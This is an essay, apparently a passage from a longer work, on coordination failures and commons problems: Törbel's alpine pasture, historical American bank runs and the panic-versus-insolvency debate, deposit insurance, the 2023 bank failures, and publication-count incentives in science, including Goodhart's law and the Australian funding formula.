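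Törbel also had unusual social advantages. Its people knew one another, expected their grandchildren to farm the same land and had similar interests. Swissinfo cites Netting's finding that the village had no resident aristocracy and no recognisable group of landless workers for at least seven centuries. A fishing fleet from a dozen countries has none of these advantages, and Ostrom's eighth principle only partly solves the problem of size. The village also kept its group small by excluding outsiders. Those who bought a meadow there still could not use the alp, and they might not have considered the arrangement a success.

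The most serious alternative explanation is that too few people were competing for the grass to ruin it. Netting found that late marriage, widely spaced births, and high rates of celibacy and emigration kept the population down before the nineteenth century. Suppose five of the ten herders in the example had emigrated, and nobody was able to keep more than two cows. Without any rule, the five who stayed would keep ten cows between them, the same number that the rule allows ten herders.

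Low pressure cannot be the whole explanation, though. Netting thinks the villagers closed their community to outsiders in 1483 because of population pressure, and severe fines would have been pointless if nobody had wanted to send extra cows. The nineteenth century is a harder test, because the population grew and land became very scarce. Ostrom credits tight controls with preventing overgrazing, but to say how much they achieved, we would need to know the condition of the grass in those decades and how many cows farmers would have sent without them.

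The alp's survival in recent decades is weaker evidence, because rising wages have made herding cattle and maintaining paths more expensive, which probably makes sending extra cows less tempting. Ostrom notes that villages that need unanimous consent to change their rules have been slower to adapt. Researchers in Törbel now study how rural areas can cope with depopulation.

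## American bank runs from 1863 to 1934, panic or weak banks

Farmers in Törbel could see how many cows their neighbours had sent to the alp, but bank depositors often learn what others are doing only when a queue forms outside, and by then it may be too late to get their money out. Bank runs were common in the United States between 1863, when Congress created a system of national banks, and 1934, when federal deposit insurance began. Economists still disagree about how often panic caused sound banks to fail and how often runs only hastened the failure of banks that were already insolvent.

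Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz made the best-known case for panic in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963). They argued that many of the banks that failed in the Great Depression were short of cash but solvent, meaning their assets were worth enough to cover their debts. Friedman later described the Bank of United States, which collapsed in New York in December 1930, as a "perfectly good bank". Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) explain in *Bank Failures*, a review of the evidence, that later historians disagreed. The bank had grown very fast, lent heavily on property while prices were falling and used fraud to hide its weakness. Examiners knew about the problems well before the run.

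### How a run can destroy a sound bank

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed that a run can ruin a bank that has made no bad loans. Suppose 100 people deposit $1 each and the bank invests the money. Each dollar returns $1.50 if the bank holds the investment to the end, but only 80 cents if it has to sell early. Twenty depositors will need cash early, but nobody knows beforehand which twenty, and the bank cannot check whether someone who asks for cash really needs it. It therefore lets anyone withdraw $1 early and divides what is left among those who wait.

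If only the 20 withdraw, the bank sells investments that cost $25 to raise the $20. The remaining $75 grows to $112.50, so the 80 people who waited get about $1.41 each. As more people withdraw, the bank has to sell more at a loss:

| Early withdrawals | Payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 20 | $1.41 |
| 40 | $1.25 |
| 57 | just over $1.00 |
| 58 | $0.98 |
| 70 | $0.63 |
| 80 or more | nothing |

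People who don't need cash do better by waiting if there are up to 57 withdrawals, and by taking their dollar out if there are 58 or more. If everybody runs, 80 people get $1 and 20 get nothing, an average of 80 cents. Waiting alone doesn't help, because a person who waits while the others run gets nothing. The game has a good and a bad equilibrium, like the stag hunt, so the run is a coordination failure in the strict sense. A depositor who thinks the others will either all stay calm or all run should wait only if calm seems at least 66% likely.

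The bank is exposed to runs because of the service it provides. Someone who invested $1 without a bank would get $1.50 by waiting but only 80 cents in an emergency. The bank pays $1.41 and $1 instead, which a cautious saver may prefer even though it is slightly less on average. If the bank paid only 80 cents for an early withdrawal, no one who left would take more than their share was worth, and a run could not hurt those who stayed. But then the bank would offer depositors nothing they could not get without it. Diamond and Dybvig add that people will still use a bank that might suffer a run if they think a run is unlikely enough.

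In this model, almost anything can start a run if it makes people expect one. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, works through a similar example in which 25 of 100 depositors need cash, and the rest do better to withdraw too once they expect more than 56.25% of depositors to withdraw. Expectations have to rise a long way from 25% to reach that point, so Diamond argues that a run needs a trigger that nearly everyone sees, such as a newspaper story. Even readers who know the story is false may withdraw, because they expect other people to believe it.

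### Global games

If a run can start for almost any reason, the model cannot predict which banks will suffer one. Economists have addressed this with models called global games, in which each person has slightly different information.

Suppose many people each decide whether to join a project. Each person who joins earns the state, a number that measures how sound the project is, plus the share of people who join, minus 1. Anyone who stays out earns nothing. If the state is below 0, people who join lose money even if everyone joins, so failure is certain. If the state is above 1, even someone who joins alone makes money, so success is certain. If the state is between 0 and 1, everyone gains if all join, but a person who joins alone loses. In that range, if they all know the exact state and know that the others know it, everyone joining and no one joining are both equilibria.

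Now suppose each person sees the state with a tiny private error, equally likely to be up or down. Anyone who sees a number below 0 stays out. A person who sees exactly 0 expects about half the others to see a lower number and stay out. At most half will join, so joining would bring at most 0 + ½ − 1 = −½. This person therefore stays out too, and so does anyone who sees a number slightly above 0.

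The argument can then be repeated. If everybody who sees less than some *x* stays out, a person who sees *x* expects at most half the others to join, and so can earn at most *x* − ½ by joining. That is a loss if *x* is below ½, so the range in which people stay out grows until it reaches ½. The same argument working down from 1 shows that everybody who sees more than ½ joins, so people switch at ½ however small their errors are.

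When the state is between 0 and ½, failure results from both a weak project and people's doubts about one another. At 0.4, everybody stays out and gets nothing, although each would have gained 0.4 if all had joined. Either a sounder project or a binding agreement to join would have prevented this failure. Below 0, no agreement would have helped. A small outside change can also have a large effect near the switch at ½. If the state falls from 0.51 to 0.49, everyone gets nothing instead of gaining 0.51.

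The single switching point depends on people relying mainly on their private impressions. If everyone sees a clear public signal, such as a front-page story, both equilibria can return.

### Fundamental runs and panic runs

In 2005 the economists Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner applied this reasoning to banks. Leaving money in the bank corresponds to joining the project, and the bank's fundamentals, meaning its real condition, correspond to the state of the world. In a fundamental run, the bank is insolvent and depositors withdraw no matter what they expect others to do. In a panic run, fundamentals are better but still below the switching point, and depositors withdraw from a bank that could have repaid them all. Above the switching point, neither kind of run happens.

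A panic run of this kind happens only at weak banks, so showing that a bank was weak does not rule out panic.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors 90, holds 10 in cash and has lent out the rest. If it runs out of cash, a receiver takes over, an official who winds up failed banks. The receiver collects a fifth less from the loans than the bank would have collected. The table gives what depositors get back in total:

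| What the loans would repay if the bank stayed open | Depositors wait | Depositors run |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 90 | 90 |
| 85 | 90 | 78 |
| 70 | 80 | 66 |

If a bank's loans are worth 105, it can pay everyone even after a run, so depositors have no reason to start one. A run on a bank with loans worth 85 costs depositors 12 that they could otherwise have kept. How weak such a bank must be before they panic depends on what they gain by leaving their money in.

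With loans worth 70, the bank will fail even without a run, but depositors lose 10 if they all wait and 24 if they all run. Each still does better by trying to withdraw first, because the bank pays early withdrawals in full and everyone else shares the loss. This is a commons problem, and reassurance cannot solve it. The real cost of such a run depends on how much value the receiver loses. A run may even save depositors money if it stops the managers from making more bad loans.

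### Could anyone have predicted the failures?

Nobody can observe what a failed bank's loans would have been worth if it had stayed open. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Failing Banks*, looked for indirect evidence in the balance sheets of about 37,000 American banks from 1863 to 2024. The data for the years before deposit insurance cover only national banks, which held federal charters, and 2,887 of these failed before 1935.

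A bank's accounts were a good guide to whether it would fail, which they should not have been if runs often destroyed healthy banks by chance. Correia and colleagues built a statistical model from a few signs of trouble, mainly low retained profits and heavy use of expensive borrowing in place of ordinary deposits, along with the bank's recent growth and the state of the economy. Given a bank that failed within a year and one that did not, the model ranks the failing bank as riskier about 86% of the time in the period before deposit insurance, and 85% of the time when it uses only information from earlier years. Banks in the worst twentieth on both profits and borrowing had a 27% chance of failing within three years, compared with 2.5% for the average bank.

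Many of the failures did involve runs. Failing banks lost an average of 14% of their deposits between their last report and their closure, and a quarter of them lost more than 20%. But the failures with large withdrawals were just as predictable as the rest. This is strong evidence against frequent random runs on healthy banks, but it doesn't rule out panic runs on weak banks, since those would be predictable too.

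### Eight to 22 per cent

To find out whether the weak banks were insolvent, Correia and colleagues looked at how much receivers collected after the failures. On average, they recovered 52% of the assets' book value. The review *Bank Failures* puts recoveries at 75% of what the banks owed, or 72% where depositors had withdrawn heavily. Receivers needed permission from a court and the federal regulator before they could sell anything, and half of them took more than about six years, so they were not simply selling everything at once at any price.

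A low recovery does not prove that a bank was insolvent before it closed, because the closure itself may have destroyed value. Suppose a bank's debts equal 85% of its assets and the receiver recovers 75%. If the failure destroyed nothing, the bank was already insolvent. But suppose the receiver collected 10% less than the bank would have, and the bank's continuing business, such as its relationships with customers, was worth another 10%. Then the bank was worth about 92% of its assets before it failed, enough to pay everyone it owed.

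If failures destroyed no value, just under 8% of them involved a run on a solvent bank. If the receiver and the loss of business each cost 10%, the share rises to 22%. Correia and colleagues regard both assumptions as extreme and call the share "modest, although not negligible". It would be higher than 22% if failures destroyed more value. The share counts a village bank and a large city bank equally, so it does not measure how much money panic cost.

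According to the review, federal examiners at the time named a run or a shortage of cash as the cause of fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 failures, though the records are missing for 1932 and 1933. They classed only 36% of the average failed bank's assets as good when it closed. In the published version of *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) conclude that the main cause of failure is "almost always and everywhere a deterioration of bank fundamentals".

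### Runs in the newspapers

Studies of failed banks leave out the banks that survived a run. To include them, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, searched 372 million newspaper articles with keywords and language models. They found 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934, of which 2,074, just over half, did not end in failure. When they compared their results with four lists compiled by people, about 95% of the events at national banks matched. Newspapers probably missed some runs on small banks, especially runs that the banks survived.

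Weak banks were more likely to suffer a run and much more likely to fail afterwards. In the weakest tenth of national banks, about 1.1% had a run in a given year, compared with less than 0.25% in the strongest tenth. The next table shows how much a run added to a national bank's chance of failing that year:

| Runs | Added chance of failure, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 38 |
| At banks in the weakest tenth | 59 |
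| At banks in the strongest tenth | about 10 |
| Started by false rumour or confusion | 11 |

The last row is the closest historical match to the accidental run in Diamond and Dybvig's model. Correia and colleagues found 53 cases in which newspapers explicitly blamed misinformation or confusion. The First National Bank of Minneapolis suffered a run after newspapers confused it with the First National Bank of Memphis, which had stopped payments. In Los Angeles in 1910, a crowd gathered to watch a famous boxer deposit his money at the Merchants National Bank, and other people mistook the crowd for a run and joined in.

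Among the strongest third of banks, these accidental runs did not raise the risk of failure. When a bank did fail, the rumour had sometimes exposed a real problem. A false rumour started a run on the First National Bank of Clovis, New Mexico, in January 1924. Examiners then classed all its assets as doubtful, and depositors recovered only 29% of their money. But 11% of 53 runs is only about six banks, so the estimate depends on very few failures.

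Most runs on strong banks followed bad news about something else, such as a fall in share prices or a run on another bank in the same city. Runs that coincided with trouble at another local bank were 14 percentage points less likely to end in the bank failing than other runs. Correia and colleagues suggest that such news makes depositors nervous, and some withdraw from healthy banks by mistake. Their reaction was still reasonable, because about 30% of these runs ended in failure.

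### What bad accounts leave open

Correia and colleagues accept that their evidence does not rule out panic runs on weak banks. The main difficulty is interpreting expensive borrowing, the sign of trouble that best predicted failure before 1934. When banks were ranked by this measure alone, a failing bank appeared riskier than a surviving one 80% of the time, compared with 68% for low retained profits. A bank may borrow at high rates because it has made losses, or because depositors are gradually leaving, in which case the higher interest then causes losses. Part of what looks like weak fundamentals would then be the result of an earlier, slower run.

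Depositors' behaviour is better evidence that most failed banks were insolvent. Almost half the banks that failed before deposit insurance already had a predicted risk of failure above 20% the year before. If depositors had withdrawn as soon as a bank looked weak enough, as attentive depositors do in a global game, banks would have failed soon after their first bad report, and few with terrible accounts would still have been open. Correia and colleagues conclude that many depositors were slow to react to public information, so runs often came late, after a bank had become insolvent.

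The early 1930s fit this account less well. Banks' financial accounts predicted the national failure rate fairly well in most periods, but far more banks failed in the Depression than they predicted. Deposits also fell more sharply before closure, by 21% on average for banks that failed between 1929 and the national bank holiday of March 1933. The economic historian Gary Richardson studied the Federal Reserve's records of why banks closed in those years and found that losses were still the main problem, but shortages of cash mattered more than usual.

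Low recoveries are also harder to interpret in a general crisis. When many banks call in loans and sell property at once, prices fall, much as forced selling pushed down shares in 1987. A bank that was solvent in the spring may be insolvent by the autumn because of what happened at other banks. Its own depositors did not cause those losses, but depositors and bankers across the country may have jointly caused part of them. Classifying banks one at a time as solvent or insolvent cannot measure that part, and the 8% to 22% range does not include it.

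Artavanis and colleagues estimated the two causes separately, using the records of individual depositors during the Greek debt crisis of 2014–15. They attributed two-thirds of withdrawals to worsening fundamentals and the rest to people's reactions to what they expected other depositors to do. Greece in those years is not a close match for America in 1893, but the estimate shows that a run can be mostly about real trouble and still involve a lot of panic.

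### How strong banks survived

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a bank keeps paying until it has nothing left. Real banks sometimes suspended instead, meaning they temporarily stopped paying out deposits. This happened in about 28% of the runs that national banks survived.

Suspension can fully solve the problem in the model. Suppose the bank with 100 depositors announces that it will stop after 20 withdrawals. People who can wait then know that they will get $1.41 whatever the others do, so they have no reason to run and the bank never has to suspend. Any limit up to 57 would work. But if the number of people who need cash is uncertain and might reach 70, a limit of 57 could leave 13 of them without it. Diamond and Dybvig found that suspension does not give the best possible result when cash needs are unpredictable.

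Banks often suspended payments before anyone knew whether they were sound. Examiners inspected them during the pause, and the sound ones reopened. The law did not authorise this practice, but examiners allowed and sometimes encouraged it. Suspensions hurt depositors who needed their money. Five years later, deposits at banks that had suspended and reopened were still lower by about 15% of each bank's earlier assets.

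Other bankers could also help. Local banks belonged to clearinghouses, associations that settled payments between their members. In a crisis, a clearinghouse could inspect a member and issue loan certificates, debts that all the members jointly guaranteed. If other banks will lend the bank whose loans are worth 85 up to 95% of that value, it can raise nearly 81. With its 10 in cash, it then has enough to pay all 90, and depositors who know this have no reason to run.

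Clearinghouses also had a commons problem, because a member that supported a rival took on risk while every bank in the city benefited from the calm. The New York clearinghouse worked well in the panic of 1873 but less well in later panics, and the review attributes the decline partly to members giving too little weight to the shared benefit.

Some banks tried to change depositors' expectations directly. Newspapers described owners who put in fresh capital or had truckloads of cash delivered in full view of the queue. Such displays of cash were more common at banks that survived. Reports of fresh capital, however, were about equally common at banks that survived and banks that failed, so owners' money may have saved some banks and been wasted on others.

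Most of these measures are ways of coordinating. A suspension makes all depositors wait, a clearinghouse lets bankers act together, and a cart full of cash gives everyone the same reason to stay calm. So the finding that strong banks rarely failed after a run applies to those that had such help available, and does not show how many would have failed without it. Good fundamentals and coordination probably depended on each other, because other bankers would rescue a bank only if they thought it was sound.

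Correia and colleagues found that national banks in cities with a clearinghouse were more likely to survive a run, although those cities may have differed in other ways. They also found that runs ended in failure more often after the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, opened in 1914. The share was about 35% before then, 60% between 1914 and 1928, and 63% from 1929 until the bank holiday. The Federal Reserve may have prevented the milder runs on healthy banks, so that the remaining runs were mostly on banks that could not be saved. It may also have displaced the private arrangements that had saved banks before.

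The clearest test comes from Mississippi, which was split between the Atlanta and St. Louis Federal Reserve districts. In the panic of 1930, the Atlanta Fed lent generously to troubled banks and the St. Louis Fed did not. Richardson and William Troost found that far fewer banks suspended operations on the Atlanta side, and that lending and business recovered faster there. Banks on both sides faced much the same economy, so the difference is good evidence that a shortage of cash closed banks that could have stayed open. It also suggests that coordination mattered more in the Depression than the failed banks' accounts alone would indicate.

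### Deposit insurance

Deposit insurance removes the reason to run. If the government guarantees every deposit, people who can wait lose nothing by waiting, and people who need cash can still get it. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, the guarantee prevents the run, so the government never has to pay out. They thought the government was the natural insurer because it can raise taxes to cover the guarantee. According to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the number of countries with deposit insurance rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades after their paper, and the paper almost certainly contributed to the increase.

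Runs became much rarer. Since the early 1990s, failing American banks have lost only about 2% of their deposits just before closure. Supervisors now usually decide whether to close a bank, as Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) show in *Supervising Failing Banks*.

But the bank in the basic model never makes a bad loan. Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* points out that once loans can fail, insurance may encourage a bank to take too much risk, because depositors will no longer run when it does. Some American states tried partial insurance schemes before 1934, and Charles Calomiris and Matthew Jaremski compared the insured banks with others. During the farm boom of the First World War, the insured banks took in more deposits, lent more and held less cash and capital. Many failed when crop prices fell. Insurance can therefore prevent a panic at a bank whose loans are worth 85, but also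 make it more likely that their value will fall to 70.

Preventing runs does not prevent the damage from bad loans. Matthew Baron, Emil Verner and Wei Xiong studied banking crises in 46 countries and found that lending and output fell severely even in crises without a panic. A bank that has lost its capital needs new capital, and cash or guarantees can only keep it open for a while.

### March 2023

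Deposit insurance covers each depositor only up to a limit, and the uninsured share of American deposits had grown considerably by March 2023, when runs broke out again. Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March and Signature Bank two days later. Like most of the banks that had failed a century earlier, both had already suffered large losses. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of their long-term securities, pushing both banks towards insolvency.

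Losses of this kind make it especially hard to separate insolvency from panic. Suppose a bank pays 100 for a bond that returns 2 a year for ten years and then repays the 100. If interest rates rise to 5%, the bond is worth only about 77, and a bank that has to sell it to pay depositors loses about 23. If the depositors stay and accept very low interest for ten years, the bank can hold the bond until it matures and repay them in full. Whether the bank is solvent depends partly on whether its depositors stay. Even without a panic, they have a good reason to leave, because they can earn 5% elsewhere.

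Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner traced runs on 22 banks that spring. Runs were more likely at banks with weak solvency or little cash on hand, as a global game predicts, and at banks with publicly traded shares, whose falling price everyone could see. Most of the 22 survived, but within days of the first failure the government had guaranteed all deposits at the two failed banks, and the Federal Reserve had offered to lend other banks the full face value of their bonds. Their survival, like that of the strong banks of the nineteenth century, therefore does not show what would have happened without intervention.

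## Scientific publishing, where careers depend on counts

It can take years to find out whether a published result is true. Universities and funders have to hire people and award grants long before then, so many of them count papers. Evolutionary biologists who joined the CNRS, France's national research agency, in 2013 had 22 publications on average, compared with 12.5 for those who joined in 2005, according to *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016). The count is a proxy for what a researcher has discovered, and researchers can raise it without discovering more.

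### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories can each work carefully or fast. Careful work produces 4 papers a year, of which 3.6 on average are sound, meaning that their main finding is true. Fast work produces 8 papers, of which 3.2 are sound. A funder divides a grant of 10 between the labs in proportion to their papers. Both labs also care about knowledge, and each values every sound paper at 0.5, whichever lab wrote it. The table gives the total value to one lab:

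| | Other lab is careful | Other lab is fast |
|---|---|---|
| This lab is careful | 8.60 | 6.73 |
| This lab is fast | 10.07 | 8.20 |

If both work carefully, each gets 5 from the grant and 3.6 from the 7.2 sound papers, for a total of 8.6. A lab that speeds up alone takes two-thirds of the grant, which more than makes up for the slight loss of sound papers. Speeding up adds 1.47 whatever the other lab does, so both work fast and each ends up with 8.2 instead of 8.6, which makes this a commons problem. When both speed up, the number of papers doubles from 8 to 16, but the number of sound ones falls from 7.2 to 6.4, and each lab still gets half the grant.

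When both labs are careful, nine in ten papers from each are sound, so the paper count is a good measure of how much sound work each lab produces. Once one lab speeds up, it publishes twice as many papers as the other but fewer sound ones.

The labs lose only because the grant is fixed. If the funder instead paid 1.25 per paper, two careful labs would still get 5 each, but two fast labs would get 10 each and be much better off. The funder would pay twice as much for fewer sound papers. The count would be just as misleading a measure for the funder, but the labs would not suffer a collective failure.

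### How a measure stops working

Goodhart said that a regularity tends to collapse under pressure, but did not explain how. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways this can happen, none of which requires a group of competitors.

The simplest form of Goodhart's law is called regressional. The measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for luck. If skill and luck contribute equally to differences in publication counts, and a researcher has ten papers more than average, about five of the extra papers are due to luck. This error occurs even when nobody cheats, and a better measure can reduce it but not remove it. The measure is still useful, since the researcher is probably more skilled than average.

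In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Someone who publishes four papers a year rather than two may be working harder, but someone who publishes eighty is probably doing something else, such as signing other people's work. Similarly, the Newfoundland catch rate stopped tracking the number of cod once the fish had crowded together.

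In the causal variant, someone raises the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which makes the grades less informative without helping the pupils learn. A university does much the same if it tells its staff to split each study into three papers.

The adversarial variant involves another person with different goals. Its best-known form is the cobra effect, named after a story from colonial India in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The two labs' response to the grant is a cobra effect from the funder's point of view. But one funder and one lab would be enough to produce a cobra effect if the funder paid for each paper.

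### Several people pushing at once

In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2019) added failures that happen only when several agents act. The paper is mainly about automated systems, but many of its examples involve people.

In accidental steering, agents together cause damage that none of them could cause alone. Suppose a result starts at 20 and rises by one for each unit of effort, up to a total of 10 units. If the total goes over 10, every unit lowers the result by one instead. Three agents who add 3 units each raise the result to 29. If a fourth also adds 3, the total reaches 12 and the result falls to 8. All four may want the same thing, but each sees only their own contribution. Manheim compares this to fishing crews in separate regions who each watch their local stock while the whole population approaches collapse.

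Better information would solve this problem, because agents who shared a goal and could see the total would stop at 10. It would not help the two labs, who already know what they are doing. Manheim cites the decline of statistical rigour in academia as an example of accidental steering, but it is a doubtful example, because researchers have been warning one another about weak studies since at least 1962. Peer review may be a better one, because a few extra papers from each lab do no harm until the total exceeds what reviewers have time to read properly.

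Manheim also describes contention, in which agents with compatible goals waste resources competing for the means to pursue them. Suppose two research teams apply for funds that would pay for 40 weeks of work, and the funder divides the money in proportion to the time each team spends on its application. In equilibrium, each team spends 10 weeks applying and wins funding for 20, a net gain of 10 weeks. If each had spent one week, it would have gained 19. Together the teams spend 20 weeks applying, half the value of the grant, even though both projects may be worthwhile and each team may be glad to see the other's results.

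Manheim calls this a coordination failure, but only in the loose sense, because the contest has just one equilibrium. Teams that valued each other's research as much as their own would have no reason to compete. They compete only if they disagree about which project matters more or don't know what the other team wants.

### "Meditations on Moloch"

Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" describes a pattern that covers many of these cases. People compete on one thing, and one of them gets ahead by giving up something else they value. The others must do the same or fall behind. In the end everyone has given it up, their relative positions are about the same as before, and all are worse off. The competition then moves on to the next thing they could sacrifice. The two labs fit this pattern because they give up careful work and still split the grant equally.

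One of Alexander's examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its pollution costs every farm $1 a month, so without filters nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone uses one, each farm earns $700. If one farmer then switches his off, he earns $999.

In another example, the citizens of an imaginary country give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day. They all hate it, but the rules require everyone to kill anybody who stops, objects or refuses to help enforce them. Alexander treats these examples as the same kind of trap, but they have different solutions. The country is a coordination failure in the strict sense, because stopping would be safe if everybody expected the others to stop. The lake is a commons problem, because a farmer who trusts the others to keep their filters on still gains $299 by switching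 off his own.

The blog Nintil replied that Alexander was too pessimistic. It suggested that in the country with the shocks, family members would admit to one another over dinner that the rules were absurd, and the agreement would spread between households until the system fell. This convincingly answers a problem of expectations. Nintil also argued that most of Alexander's traps disappear if people are 95% selfish instead of completely selfish.

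Taken literally, 5% concern for others would not be enough in either of the commons problems. A filter costs its owner $299 after his own $1 saving and gives the other farmers $999 in total, so he would have to value their income at about 30% of his own to keep it on. When a lab speeds up, it gains 1.47 and the other lab loses 1.87, so it would have to value the other lab's interests at about 79% of its own to hold back.

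Nintil's stronger argument is that people usually meet more than once. A lab that speeds up gains 1.47 once, but loses 0.4 in every later year if the other lab then speeds up too. The prospect of those losses could restrain two labs that know each other well, as it could herders who expect to share a pasture for life. It is less likely to restrain thousands of labs that cannot tell who is cutting corners.

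Nintil also objects that property and law exist to solve such problems. A single owner of the whole lake would install every filter, because that would bring in $700,000 a month instead of nothing. Other readers complained that the essay hardly mentions remedies economists have studied for a century, such as taxes on pollution. Alexander did discuss governments and social codes, but warned that the people who run them face competitive pressures too.

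A further reply, *Moloch*, examines whether competitors can trade one value for another. Competition between politicians will drive out substance if they can win on appearance alone, but it cannot if voters demand a minimum of both. A journal sets this kind of minimum when it refuses every paper without open data, so a lab cannot make up for missing data by submitting more papers.

Alexander argued that no scientist gains by being the first to adopt stricter statistics, because stricter statistics produce fewer exciting results. This is one of the cases where Nintil mostly agreed with him, at least for the social sciences, but Nintil thought that many scientists also don't know what is wrong with their methods.

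### Bad methods without bad intentions

Smaldino and McElreath showed that methods can get worse even if no scientist responds to the incentives. In their computer model, 100 labs test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true, and journals publish every positive result but no negative ones. The labs never cheat. At each step one of the older labs closes, and a lab that has done well from publishing founds a new one, which copies its methods with small random changes. Careless methods spread because the labs that use them publish more and so found more new labs.

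The key quantity is effort, which can range from 1 to 100 and starts at 75. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. Smaldino and McElreath held the chance of detecting a true effect at 80% and let effort evolve, and it fell until it reached the minimum. Their formulas imply these results for every 1,000 chances to begin a study:

| | Effort of 75 | Effort of 1 |
|---|---|---|
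| Studies begun | 625 | 1,000 |
| True findings published | 50 | 80 |
| False findings published | 28 | 600 |

The careless lab publishes more true findings as well as far more false ones, because it runs more studies. In this model, the harm comes from the drop in the share of papers that are true, from 64% to 12%, which leaves readers unable to tell what to believe. In the two-lab example, by contrast, the number of sound papers falls. If other scientists could check results easily, the careless labs in the model might even do some good, but Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that psychologists repeat fewer than 1% of their field's studies.

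"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" uses a model of competing labs to test whether more replication would keep them careful. In one version, a lab whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing, and the effort labs put into rigor still fell. It also fell, though more slowly, when half of all studies were replications. Some careless labs escape being checked, and other labs copy them because they publish so much.

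*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent attempt to rebuild the model from its description, which uncovered a coding error in the original. In the corrected version, labs turned increasingly to replication, because journals in the model accept every replication. After about 730,000 steps they did almost nothing else, but they replicated carelessly. Eventually careless new studies brought greater rewards and the labs went back to those, and the original conclusion still held.

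A model shows that research methods could get worse, but the evidence that they have is weaker. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small, real effect, and this did not improve over the five decades. This is good evidence that decades of advice had failed to improve methods, but it does not show that methods were getting worse. They may already have been about as weak as journals would accept.

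Researchers could also run the same weak studies deliberately, to advance their careers. *Reproducibility of science* cites a model in which ambitious researchers do best by running small studies with a 10 to 40% chance of detecting a real effect, and half of what they publish is wrong. If reforms changed the rewards, these researchers would change their methods immediately, but a researcher who had learned poor methods from a successful supervisor might not know that anything was wrong.

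Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, found a more hopeful result by changing one assumption. In their model, effort also helps a lab choose better hypotheses, raising the share that are true from 1% to as much as 25%. A lab that cuts its effort slightly therefore tests worse hypotheses, gets fewer positive results and publishes less. This made careful science stable, although careless science remained stable too. Giving every lab the better hypotheses regardless of effort did not help, because the labs then had no reason to make an effort.

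Like the stag hunt, this model has two stable outcomes, but without replication, how much a lab publishes depends only on its own methods, not on what other labs do. A completely careless lab publishes the most because it declares every hypothesis true, while a careful lab gets a positive result from fewer than three in ten. Careful science survives because labs change their methods in small steps, and the first steps towards carelessness do not increase how much they publish. A lab that became completely careless all at once would publish more than careful labs, unless reviewers noticed that it confirmed every hypothesis it tested.

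### Australia's publication formula

The best-known real case is Australia, where universities began reporting their publications to the government in 1993. In 1995 the government added the count to the formula that divided research funds among them. An article in *Nature* earned the same credit as one in an obscure refereed journal. Butler (2004), in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, calculated that a paper was worth A$761 to a university in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002.

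As in the two-lab example, the universities were dividing a fixed sum. In 1996 they shared A$32.1 million according to 42,259 publication units. If every university had doubled its count, each unit would have been worth half as much and none of them would have gained.

Butler ranked scientific journals by how often other papers cited their articles, divided them into quarters, and measured the Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each quarter. The table shows how much that share changed:

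| Journals | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

Butler considered several outside causes. New universities had joined the system, but they accounted for less than a third of the extra output. Staff numbers had grown, but no faster than before. Hospitals, government agencies and the national research organisation CSIRO received no money under the formula, and their output had no similar turning point. This comparison is the strongest part of the case, because a general change in Australian science or in the journals should have affected them too.

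Part of the increase may have come from researchers switching to indexed journals rather than writing more papers. Universities had to prove that a journal was peer reviewed unless it appeared in the main citation indexes, which Butler also used to measure output.

The dispute is mostly about quality. Butler, in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), concluded that output had risen while its impact had declined. Australia fell from sixth to tenth among 11 rich countries in citation impact between 1988 and 1993. It is hard to blame the formula for that fall, because it did not include publications until 1995. Butler blamed a broader culture of evaluation, which had begun earlier and is harder to date.

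Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) used a longer run of data in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* and found that both output and quality had risen after the reforms. They could hardly find the decline even when they reconstructed Butler's data, and concluded that any effect of the funding on quality was positive. According to *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019), Butler replied that Australians had published more in high-impact journals but had increased their output in low-impact ones faster. She also denied that a paper in a low-impact journal is necessarily poor.

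Some of these claims are compatible, because a university can publish more good papers while the average quality of its papers falls. Suppose it publishes 100 papers in each quarter of journals, ranked by citations, and its output then rises as shown in the last column of the table. It would publish 128 papers in the most cited journals, but their share of its output would fall from 25% to 21%. The two sides also measured different things. *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (2023) separates measures based on the prestige of journals from those based on citations to the papers themselves, and a paper can do well on one and badly on the other.

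There is therefore fairly good evidence that Australian universities responded to the count, but not that their research got worse. Neither side measured how many of the findings were true. Citations are themselves a proxy, and they tend to rise when everyone publishes more, because each new paper cites older ones. *Science of science* (2022) raises the question of how to separate that effect from a real improvement in quality.

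### Paper mills, and what else has changed

Paper mills are businesses that produce fake or worthless papers and sell authorship on them. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every year and a half, compared with about every 15 years for scientific papers overall. Part of that growth may reflect investigators getting better at spotting such papers, but they certainly still miss many.

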